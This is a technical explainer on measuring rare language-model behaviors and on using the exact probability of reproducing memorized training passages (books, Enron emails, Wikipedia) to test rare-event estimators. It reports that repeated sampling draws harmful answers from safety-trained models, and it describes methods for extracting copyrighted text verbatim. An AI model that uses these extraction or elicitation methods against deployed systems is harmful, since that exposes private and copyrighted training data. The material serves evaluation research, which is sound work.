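# Testing estimates of rare model behavior on memorized training text

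## Why rare model behaviors are hard to measure

A language model is a program that continues text. The same prompt can lead to many different continuations, some of them very rare. For example, a model that nearly always refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still explain it once in a million attempts. Rare-event estimation tries to measure such chances without running the model millions or billions of times. Several methods now do this, but their estimates are hard to check because the true probability is usually unknown. Text that a model has memorized from its training data may offer a way to check them, because anyone with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate how likely it is to repeat a given passage. Rare behaviors are hard to measure because of how models produce text and how many trials it takes to count rare events.

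### From scores to text

Language models read and produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding scheme then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, then draws a token at random. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens more strongly. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

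The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. In principle, one could add up this product over every harmful output, but there are too many to do this in practice. Even GPT-2 Small, an old model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different outputs of only ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

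The decoding scheme can determine whether a behavior appears at all. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding fails to reproduce a training passage because the correct token ranks second at one step. Top-k sampling with k = 40 reproduces the same passage with probability 16.2%. So the probability of a behavior means little unless the prompts and decoding scheme are specified.

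### Small probabilities at large scale

If a model answers a million queries a day, a behavior with probability 10⁻⁶ per query will occur once a day on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, but its formula conflates that average with the chance of at least one occurrence on a given day, which is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

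A million queries is a small number for today's language models. OpenAI had passed a billion users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and Angell and colleagues put the number of queries to language models in the billions per day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million behavior occurs about a thousand times daily.

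### The cost of direct sampling

The obvious way to measure such a chance is direct sampling, or Monte Carlo: run the model N times, count the outputs that show the behavior, and divide by N. On average the answer is right. The trouble is its spread. If the true probability is μ, each run is like the toss of a very lopsided coin, and the estimate has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/N). Dividing by μ gives the error relative to the quantity of interest, which for small μ is close to

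1/√(Nμ).

The relative error depends on Nμ, the expected number of events, or hits. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 hits, however rare the event, and halving the error takes four times as many. For μ = 10⁻⁹, 100 hits take about 10¹¹ samples, the figure that Yang and colleagues give. They measured 0.0046 seconds per ten-token output for GPT-2 Small on one data-center processor, so 10¹¹ outputs would take almost 15 years. Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion parameters, took 0.0501 seconds per output and would need nearly 160 years. Both models are tiny by current standards, and ten tokens is only enough for a phrase. Using more processors would shorten the wait but not lower the total cost.

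Often the sample contains no event at all, but it still puts an upper limit on the true rate. If the true probability is μ, the chance of seeing no event in N independent runs is (1 − μ)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for μ gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N because ln 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/N rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula, which at the same confidence level requires 299 runs without an event to put the rate below 1% and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%.

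| Probability μ | Samples for a 10% standard error | Clean samples for an upper limit of μ | Events per day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 3 thousand | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3 billion | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound, so any lower rate remains possible. A million clean samples are compatible with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which at a million queries a day means three failures daily, and also with a rate of zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the same limit as a weight of evidence. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result favors a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14. The factor drops to 1.3 when the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, and to practically 1 when they are 0.0005% and 0.001%. Telling a rate from half that rate is a strict demand, but a looser comparison would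 support the same conclusion, that clean tests provide a good deal of evidence about common harms and almost none about very rare ones.

Large laboratories face the same limit at lower frequencies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replayed de-identified ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used a grading model to count misbehavior. For a companion audit of some 700,000 items of real traffic, they calculated that the lowest frequency at which they could count on noticing a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003%, or one item in 35,000. This is nearly seven times 3/N because they required ten occurrences before assuming that the audit would catch a problem, and allowed for as many as ten new problems at once. They add that a catastrophic failure with a frequency of one in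 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance that it would is about 10%.) Their worst forecast was 21 times too low, apparently mostly because the simulation differed from the live product, an error that more samples would not fix.

### Unusual prompts and unusual draws

A behavior can be rare because the prompt is unusual or because the output is. In the first case (prompt rarity), the model misbehaves reliably, but only on an input that hardly anyone types. In the second (output rarity), the prompt is ordinary and the model answers it well nearly every time, but very occasionally the random sampling of tokens produces a bad answer.

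A behavior's overall rate is the average, over all the prompts that users send, of each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behavior. Suppose the overall rate is one in a million. Under pure prompt rarity, one prompt in a million triggers the behavior every time, and anyone who finds that prompt can reproduce the failure at will. Under pure output rarity, every prompt has the same one-in-a-million chance of triggering the behavior, so a search for a prompt that reliably triggers it will fail. Direct sampling from real traffic gives the same rate in both cases. Most deployments presumably have a mix of both kinds of rarity.

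Most methods for estimating rare events address either rare prompts or rare outputs, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) sorts recent work by this distinction. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study rare prompts by asking how often a random prompt makes a deterministic model rank a chosen token highest. Angell et al. and Yang et al. hold the prompt fixed and study rare outputs. The distinction is less clear in practice because ordinary rewordings of a request can shift its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, as Angell et al. found.

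The same group found good evidence that rare harmful outputs exist. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as a request for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around safety training. Under greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

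Another language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, judged these outputs, and a score of 0.75 or more out of 1 counted as harmful. With 10,000 tries per request, even a very good judge can distort the result. One that wrongly flagged a harmless answer once in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on about 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The actual judge cannot have had that error rate for every model, because Olmo-3-7B came out at only 17.9%. If its rate of false alarms was similar for all five models, false alarms alone cannot account for the 74.0%. The evidence that rare harmful outputs exist therefore looks solid, but the exact percentages are less certain.

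### The validation problem

Other estimators need far fewer samples than direct sampling does. Importance sampling, for example, draws from a changed distribution in which the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Testing any such method requires a reference probability, either the exact value or a very precise measurement of it. Direct sampling can supply that reference only for events common enough that hardly anyone needs another estimator. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to a correction that Wu and Hilton apply to their estimates because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a user of the method would be trying to find.

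One way to get a reference rate for a rare behavior is to draw a very large number of samples. For each kind of prompt they studied, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, through each of three very small models, then limited their estimators to 65,536 model calls. Even in 4.3 billion samples, an event with probability 10⁻⁹, the bottom of their range, occurs only about four times, which leaves a relative standard error of nearly 50% on the reference. Another option is to study more common events. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, so their smallest nonzero reference is 10⁻⁴, and a single hit in 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

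An estimator's own diagnostics are not enough to show whether its estimate is accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that importance sampling can look stable on the samples drawn while missing whole groups of outputs that belong to the event.

A good test therefore has to meet several demands together:

- Known probability. Someone must be able to establish the reference independently of the estimator, and much more precisely.
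- A clear event. Anyone who looks at an output should reach the same verdict on whether the event occurred. A judge that raises a false alarm once in 100,000 outputs is useless for a behavior that occurs once in a billion.
- A wide range of rarities. A method that does well at 10⁻⁴ may return zero at 10⁻⁸.
- Realism. The event should resemble the failures that people worry about, in outputs of realistic length from models of the kind that people use.

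Existing tests trade off realism, rarity and verifiability. Yang and colleagues, who regard events with all three properties as a research topic in their own right, gave up some realism. Most of their events consist of one particular token, such as "ThumbnailImage", appearing somewhere in a short output. This allowed them to obtain a reference value near 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of only 0.74%. Harmful answers are more realistic events, but only a fallible judge can identify them in bulk, and obtaining a reference value is impractical at the lowest probabilities.

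Memorized training text may be a better test case by all of these criteria. Verbatim memorization means that a model has retained a training passage well enough to reproduce it exactly. It has real consequences. The Stanford AI Lab cites an exhibit from The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI that showed GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles word for word from their opening sentences. Comparing two strings shows whether the output matches the passage, so no person or model has to judge it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that one pass of the model over a passage is enough to compute the probability of an exact continuation, without sampling. Models also retain some passages far more firmly than others, so the probabilities should range from near certainty to almost zero. Memorized text is still an imperfect test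 case, because a match does not prove memorization. The Stanford AI Lab found a model that could produce a supposedly memorized sequence before it had seen that sequence in training. A single fixed string is also a much simpler target than harmful advice, which a model can word in countless ways.

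## Computing the exact chance that a model repeats a training passage

The chance that a language model produces a particular text is the product of the text's token probabilities, so computing it doesn't require sampling. For a passage z from the training data, this product is the extraction probability p_z, the chance that the model continues with exactly the rest of the passage when prompted with the first part.

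### The calculation step by step

Most studies use passages of 100 tokens, which is typically 300 to 400 characters. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Split the passage into a prefix, usually the first 50 tokens, and a suffix, the other 50.
2. Feed the whole passage to the model, suffix included. At each position the model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the true text up to that point.
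3. Turn the scores at each suffix position into probabilities under the chosen decoding scheme. At temperature 1 the standard formula is enough. For top-k sampling with k = 40, first discard all but the 40 highest scores, so that the surviving tokens share the full probability.
4. At each suffix position, read off the probability of the token that really comes next in the passage.
5. Multiply these 50 probabilities.

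Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text and reading off the probability of each token, instead of letting the model write. Suppose a suffix has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product, p_z, is 0.36. Half of the samples that get the first token right will get the second wrong. The calculation still continues from the correct second token, because only samples that match the passage to the end count as a repetition.

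For a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of j tokens, the formula is

p_z = ∏ Pr(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) = exp( ∑ log Pr(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) ),

where t runs from a + 1 to a + j and Pr is the probability after step 3. The two forms are equal, but the second is safer on a computer, where a product of many small numbers can fall below the smallest number that the machine can store. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* gives an extreme case: if all 32,000 tokens of a vocabulary are equally likely at every step, the product rounds to zero at the 72nd token. The sum of the logarithms stays comfortably within range.

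Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues introduced this way of measuring memorization in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, feeding each passage to the model one token at a time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in their study of books, got all the scores from a single pass over each passage, which is faster than generating even one greedy continuation. With Pythia 1B, a small open model, they processed 10,000 passages in about two and a half minutes on four data-center processors. Anyone who stores the scores can also compute p_z for another decoding scheme, or for a different split between prefix and suffix, without running the model again.

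Computing p_z takes one pass, however small p_z is. Estimating a p_z of 10⁻⁹ by direct sampling would take about 10¹¹ outputs.

### Why most values are tiny

Because p_z is a product of 50 probabilities, it shrinks quickly as they fall below 1. If every suffix token has a probability of 0.9, p_z is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 5 in 1,000. At 0.7 per token it is about 2 in 10⁸, and at 0.5 it is about 1 in 10¹⁵. When the probabilities vary, the average to use is the geometric mean, the single value that gives the same product. The ordinary average can be badly misleading. A suffix with 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01 has an ordinary average of 0.97, but its p_z is only 0.006.

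Memorized text is useful for testing estimators because memorization can raise the chance of an exact 50-token match to almost any level. For a passage the model has not memorized, that chance is usually too small to matter in practice. For some memorized passages it is above 90%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.998 per token.

### What a yes-or-no test misses

The older and still common test is greedy extraction. The tester gives the model the prefix, decodes greedily and checks whether the output matches the suffix, which gives a yes-or-no result for each passage.

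A passage can fail the greedy test even though the model sometimes repeats it under sampling. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculated p_z for a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, under top-k sampling with k = 40. The result was 0.1431, so the model repeats the suffix exactly about one time in seven. Greedy decoding never does, because it produces a slightly different continuation that has almost the same probability, 0.1477.

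The opposite error can also occur, because a passage passes the greedy test whenever each of its tokens ranks first, however low their probabilities. A passage of fifty tokens that each rank first with a probability of 0.5 would pass, but sampling at temperature 1 would almost never produce it. A greedy result is therefore a valid reference probability only for greedy decoding, where the chance is always 0 or 1.

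### How many tries it takes

Hayes and colleagues base their measure on the assumption that a user can send the same prompt many times. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples from its prefix include the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more.

The link to p_z takes only a few lines. As with clean runs in a safety test, n independent samples all miss the suffix with probability (1 − p_z)^n. The chance of at least one hit is what remains, and it has to reach p:

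1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p.

Rearranging gives (1 − p_z)^n ≤ 1 − p. Both sides are below 1 and have negative logarithms, so the inequality flips on division by log(1 − p_z):

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

When p_z = 0.001, it takes 693 tries to have an even chance of producing the suffix at least once, and 2,995 tries to have a 95% chance. The first hit takes 1/p_z tries on average, which here is 1,000. For the *Gatsby* passage, five tries give a better-than-even chance and 20 give a 95% chance.

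| Geometric mean per token | p_z for 50 tokens | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.70 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 39 million | 167 million |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula against real sampling. For 250 Wikipedia passages from the training data of Pythia 6.9B, they generated 1,000 continuations of each prefix and found that the results agreed with the formula's predictions. With 1,000 samples per prefix, this check is informative only for probabilities of about one in a thousand or higher. But p_z is calculated directly from the model's output probabilities, not estimated from samples, so it should also be accurate at smaller values, apart from rounding error.

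### Results on emails

For their main experiments, Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, a large public training dataset. They tested four sizes of Pythia and the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, all trained on the Pile. Each prefix and each suffix was 50 tokens long, and the decoding scheme was top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1.

Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With unlimited tries under top-k sampling, the shares rise to 9.04% and 16.07%. These larger shares include every suffix with a p_z above zero, however small, and the later book study describes such a maximum as only a very loose upper bound on memorization.

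Results for a limited number of tries are more informative. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails that a user could extract with 99.9% probability exceeded the greedy rate only after 169 tries. At 50% probability, the share exceeded that rate after 17 tries. The formula gives a p_z of about 4% for both pairs of numbers, so about 1.3% of the emails had a p_z of at least 4%. The number of tries (n) and the required probability of extraction (p) are another way of expressing that threshold.

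The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but the researchers found more extractable emails in GPT-Neo at every number of tries. A developer who looked only at greedy extraction would have wrongly concluded that Pythia was the greater risk.

The most useful finding for testing rare-event estimators is how widely the probabilities vary. For 4.4% of the emails, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the email within 500,000 tries, which corresponds to a p_z of at least 5 in a million. Since 9.04% had a p_z above zero, about half of the emails that the model could reproduce at all had a p_z below 5 in a million. One model and one dataset therefore supply hundreds of known probabilities in the range where direct sampling takes a lot of compute.

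### Results on books

Copyright disputes usually concern particular works, and averages over random passages give little information about any one text. The book study therefore tested 14 models with openly available weights on each of 200 books separately. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers drew half at random and picked the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

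They slid a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and calculated p_z for the second half, or suffix, of every window. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 windows. Their summary measure, extraction coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose p_z exceeds a given threshold. In total they ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took 394 days of processor time.

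Most models had memorized little of most books. Comparing *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, shows how large the exceptions were.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p_z ≥ 1% | At p_z ≥ 10% | At p_z ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
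| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages, so a low average can hide a book that a model has memorized almost entirely. However, coverage must be higher than the share of individual windows above the threshold, at least where memorization is patchy. With steps of ten characters, some 15 to 20 overlapping suffixes contain any given character, and the character counts as covered if just one of them passes the threshold.

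The researchers also demonstrated memorization of *Harry Potter* more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue using beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several promising continuations at each step. The model produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire novel, apart from the chapter headings, which the researchers inserted themselves.

### Why 0.001 counts as memorized

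The study counted a passage as extracted only if its p_z was at least 0.001. Over 50 tokens, that requires a geometric mean probability of 87.1% per token. Could a model reach that level on text it had never seen, simply by being good at predicting English?

The researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after all 14 models had been trained. Copyright notices and quotations from older sources scored high, as expected for text that appears all over the internet, but nothing else reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B prefixes of up to 800 tokens from one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, to test whether more context made the text easier to predict. At each of the three longest prefix lengths, only one of about 62,000 windows exceeded 10⁻¹⁶. The researchers also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted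 books, on books from Books3. It reached the threshold only for boilerplate and passages that are easy to find online.

The threshold is thus millions of times higher than anything the researchers saw in new, unique prose. They set it that high because they would rather miss some memorized passages than count lucky guesses, and they say that a lower threshold would need many more such checks. The margin may be smaller for other kinds of text. When Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from outside its training data, taken from a spam classification dataset, 0.3% had a p_z of about 5 in a million or more. The threshold of 0.001 is still about 200 times higher than 5 in a million. Perhaps emails are more formulaic than fiction, or some of these closely resembled messages in the training data.

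The threshold affects claims about memorization, which also depend on where else a text appears, but it doesn't affect the calculation. A p_z of 10⁻⁹ is as good a reference probability as one of 0.1, whether or not the model memorized the passage.

### The limits of "exact"

The value of p_z is exact in that it has no sampling error, but it measures something narrow, and several details of the setup can change it.

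The value of p_z applies to only one prefix. A longer prefix often makes a memorized passage much easier to extract. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage at the 0.001 threshold rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. When Cooper's group added the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which Hayes and colleagues had left out, the share of Enron emails with a nonzero p_z on Pythia 1B rose from 5.27% to 5.52%. Because p_z doesn't cover all the other prompts that might lead to the same passage, it doesn't measure how often a model repeats training text in ordinary use.

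Each value of p_z also applies to only one decoding scheme. Under top-k sampling, p_z is exactly zero if even one suffix token falls outside the k most probable. With k = 40 on Pythia 2.8B, p_z was zero for roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron emails, while at temperature 1 without top-k it was nonzero for all of them. A larger k can raise p_z from zero, but it can also lower a p_z that was already positive, because more tokens share the probability. Zeros are of little use for testing an estimator because relative error is undefined when the true value is zero. Sampling at temperature 1 without top-k is better for getting a wide range of small but nonzero values.

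A model can usually produce the same string from more than one sequence of tokens, for instance with one token for a whole word or two tokens for its halves. The calculation covers only the standard tokenization, so the total chance of producing the string is at least p_z and may be slightly higher. An estimator that compares outputs as text, not as tokens, estimates this total chance. Near copies, with a word or a comma changed, do not count.

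Rounding limits the precision of the smallest values. Large models usually run on 16-bit numbers, and small errors in the scores add up over the suffix. According to the book study, only the order of magnitude is reliable for a p_z of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With small models, researchers can avoid most of this error by running the calculation at higher precision. They should also use the same precision for the reference and the estimator under test, because a change in precision slightly changes the model.

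The most practical limit on the calculation is that it needs the probability of every token in a text the tester supplies. These probabilities are easy to get from a model with open weights, but many commercial services withhold them. A tester who can see only a service's outputs has to go back to direct sampling and count exact matches. The calculation also works better on models that simply continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

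## Estimating the chance of a near copy

The extraction probability p_z covers a single string, so it leaves out near copies that any reader would recognize. For the *Gatsby* passage on Llama 1 13B, the greedy continuation and another version, which has a probability of 0.0671, differ from the true suffix only slightly in punctuation. Together with the true suffix, they have a probability of 0.358, two and a half times p_z, and the model can produce many other versions.

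The exact calculation still gives the probability of each version separately. The chance of a near copy is the sum of these probabilities, but there are far too many versions to go through one by one.

### Measuring small differences

Counting near copies requires a rule for how much two texts may differ. Cooper and colleagues, in their March 2026 study of near copies, use two standard measures, both of which count tokens:

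- Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of the same length have different tokens.
- Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-token edits (substitutions, insertions and deletions) that turns one text into the other.

The two measures differ when part of a text shifts. If a model drops the first token of a 50-token suffix and adds a token at the end, the Hamming distance can be as high as 50, though two edits repair the text. The third *Gatsby* version has a Hamming distance of 22 and a Levenshtein distance of 2. For texts of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because replacing every mismatched token always repairs the text.

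Given a distance measure and a tolerance ε, the near-verbatim extraction probability is

p_{z,ε} = ∑ Pr(v | prefix),

where the sum runs over every token sequence v that is as long as the true suffix and at most ε away from it. With ε = 0, only the exact suffix remains and the sum is p_z. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* had already defined extraction within a tolerance, and its formula for the number of tries carries over if p_{z,ε} takes the place of p_z.

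The size of the set is easy to work out for Hamming distance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token suffix, there are C(50, r) ways to choose r positions and 31,999 wrong tokens for each, so the number of strings is

∑ C(50, r) × 31,999^r, for r from 0 to ε.

There are 1,599,951 strings within one substitution of a suffix, about 1.25 × 10¹² within two, and about 7 × 10²⁸ within five, the tolerance in most of the experiments. The set of strings within the same Levenshtein distance is at least as large. Evaluating every string within two substitutions of a single suffix would take about 600 years at the speed the book study reached with Pythia 1B.

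Most of these strings add almost nothing to the total probability. For example, a model will practically never write a version of the passage with "jazz" in place of "the". Nearly all of the probability comes from a small part of the set, and the difficulty is finding that part.

Harmful behavior poses the same problem, because its probability is also a sum over a huge number of wordings. Success on single fixed strings doesn't show that an estimator can handle such a sum. Near copies are a closer match because they also form a huge set of outputs, and a short program can still check whether an output belongs to the set. They are an easy version of the problem, though, because every near copy resembles one text that the tester already has.

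### What sampling would cost

Direct sampling avoids the enumeration, because the tester only has to count the outputs within the tolerance. But it takes as many samples as for any other equally rare event. The tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near copy when the probability is 0.01, and about 100,000 for a reliable estimate when it is 0.001.

Cooper and colleagues compare methods by how many tokens the model must process for one passage with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

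| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Exact probability of one string | 100 |
| Their beam search | 1,030 |
| 3,000 samples (enough to detect a probability of 0.001) | 147,050 |
| 100,000 samples (enough to estimate it) | 4,900,050 |

The sampling figures are calculated as if the model processes the prefix once and reuses the result, which common software does not do by default. Drawing 100,000 samples for one passage is feasible, but doing so for all of *The Great Gatsby*, which the study cuts into 13,390 overlapping passages, would take about 1.3 billion samples.

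### Searching for the likely copies

Their alternative is a modified version of beam search, the method that reproduced *Harry Potter* from its opening words. In the standard setup it keeps 20 partial continuations and follows top-k sampling with k = 40:

1. Run the model on the prefix and keep the 20 most probable next tokens. Each one starts a partial continuation.
2. For each partial continuation, take the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows next and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. This gives 800 longer candidates.
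3. Multiply the probability of each partial continuation by that of its new token.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last token of the suffix. After the last token, skip the discarding and keep all 800 candidates.
6. Compare each candidate with the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

The total can never exceed the true near-verbatim probability. Every candidate is a different token sequence, so the sum counts nothing twice. Each candidate's probability is exact, because step 3 is the same multiplication that produces p_z. The 800 candidates include only some of the possible matches, and omitting the others can only lower the sum. For example, if the near copies of a passage have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the search finds only the first two, the total is 0.40 and the true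 probability is 0.47.

For the *Gatsby* passage on Llama 1 13B, the search shows that the chance of a near copy is at least 0.468 with one edit allowed and at least 0.716 with five. A near copy is therefore at least five times as likely as an exact one.

A bound of zero would also be valid, so the guarantee alone doesn't make the method useful. The method should give a higher bound because a probable continuation can contain few improbable tokens. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, because 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001. Each of the other 41 or more tokens has a probability above 0.5, so it must be the model's first choice at its position. The tokens in such a continuation will usually all rank near the top.

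The search provably keeps any continuation whose probability is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. To displace it, 20 other candidates would have to be at least as probable at some step, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 1. Most of the passages that the study counts as extractable have no single continuation that probable, so for those passages the evidence that the search works comes from experiments.

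The researchers also tried a variant that discards a partial continuation as soon as no ending could bring it within the tolerance, which frees places for candidates that could still qualify. This variant can do worse than the basic search, and the researchers constructed an example where it does, but in a full set of runs on *Winnie-the-Pooh* it always found at least as many extractable passages.

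### One comparison with sampling

To check the bound independently, the researchers drew three sets of 10,000 samples from Llama 2 7B for one *Gatsby* passage and counted the outputs within five edits of it. The search had given a lower bound of about 0.01, which was 89.4% of the average sampling estimate. The search took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, but 20 actual samples produced no near copy.

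The 89.4% figure has a wide margin of error. A probability of about 0.011 yields a little over 300 hits in 30,000 samples, for a relative standard error of between 5% and 6%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. That is still a good result for so little computation, but it concerns only one passage, one model and a probability that ordinary sampling can measure fairly easily.

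### Results on Wikipedia and novels

The study counts a passage as extractable if its bound is at least 0.001. For OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, the researchers tested the first 100 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from that data. With the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, the search found 2.57% of the passages extractable within five edits and 1.42% exactly. Greedy decoding found 1.62% within five edits and 0.61% exactly.

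The search gives 1.42% for exact matches but misses some of them, and the exact calculation gives 1.61%. Allowing five edits therefore raises the share by about 60%, rather than the 80% found by comparing the two search results. The increase could be larger, because the search's figure of 2.57% with five edits allowed may also be too low.

The differences are larger for *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 2 70B. On that model, 1,606 passages fell short of the threshold for exact copies but reached it for near copies, compared with 76 on the 7B model. p_z was exactly zero for 1,289 of the 1,606 passages. The average bound across all 1,606 was 0.086, and the largest was 0.863.

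That extreme case comes from a typo in the researchers' copy of the book, which reads "whe Daisy tumbled short of his dreams". The model writes "when", and the version with only this correction has a probability of 0.628. In another case, with a p_z of zero and a bound of 0.822, the main difference is a space. A p_z of zero can therefore mean that the tester's copy is slightly wrong, even when the model has memorized the passage very well. As a reference probability, p_z is correct for the string the tester supplied, but that may not be the string the model memorized.

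No fixed correction would turn p_z into the chance of a near copy. Cooper and colleagues calculated what share of each extractable passage's bound comes from the exact string. The median share was 62% for Pythia 12B on Enron emails and 28% for Llama 2 7B on *Gatsby*, but only 0.03% for OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia.

In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measure inexact memorization by counting the suffix tokens that are not the model's first choice given the true text before them. By this measure, they class about 90% of training sequences as partly memorized. The count can't replace an edit distance, because a single wrong choice can change the rest of an output. It also doesn't give the probability of a near copy.

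The limit of five edits also affects the results. On *Winnie-the-Pooh* with Llama 2 70B, the basic search found 895 extractable passages within five edits. Replacing the edit limit with a cutoff on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures shared runs of words, raised the count to 1,012 on the same search output. The BLEU cutoff added 123 passages that the edit limit had excluded, mostly because of line breaks and punctuation, and dropped six of the original 895. By eye, the passages in both groups were plainly copies. The reference probability therefore depends on how a near copy is defined, even when a program checks for matches.

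### Agreement across many passages

The appendices contain no second comparison with sampling. They do compare the search with the exact calculation on thousands of passages, but only for exact copies. These are the shares of passages that each method found to have a p_z of at least 0.001:

| Model and text | Exact calculation | Search | Search ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.69% | 0.55% | 0.80 |
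| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 1.61% | 1.42% | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1B, Enron emails | 1.92% | 1.54% | 0.80 |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 6.52% | 6.10% | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B, *Gatsby* | 1.21% | 1.22% | 1.01 |
| Llama 2 70B, *Gatsby* | 20.91% | 20.30% | 0.97 |

The *Gatsby* rows use the variant that discards candidates early once they can no longer qualify, which may be why they agree better. In exact arithmetic, a lower bound could not give a ratio above 1. Such ratios arise because the two methods run the model slightly differently, and rounding can push a borderline passage over the threshold.

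This is useful evidence about one part of the method. When the target is a single string, the search either returns its full probability or loses it, so the ratio shows how often the search keeps the string. On OLMo 2 7B, the search lost 14 of 69 passages. The lost passages reportedly had relatively low probabilities, which fits the reasoning about probable continuations.

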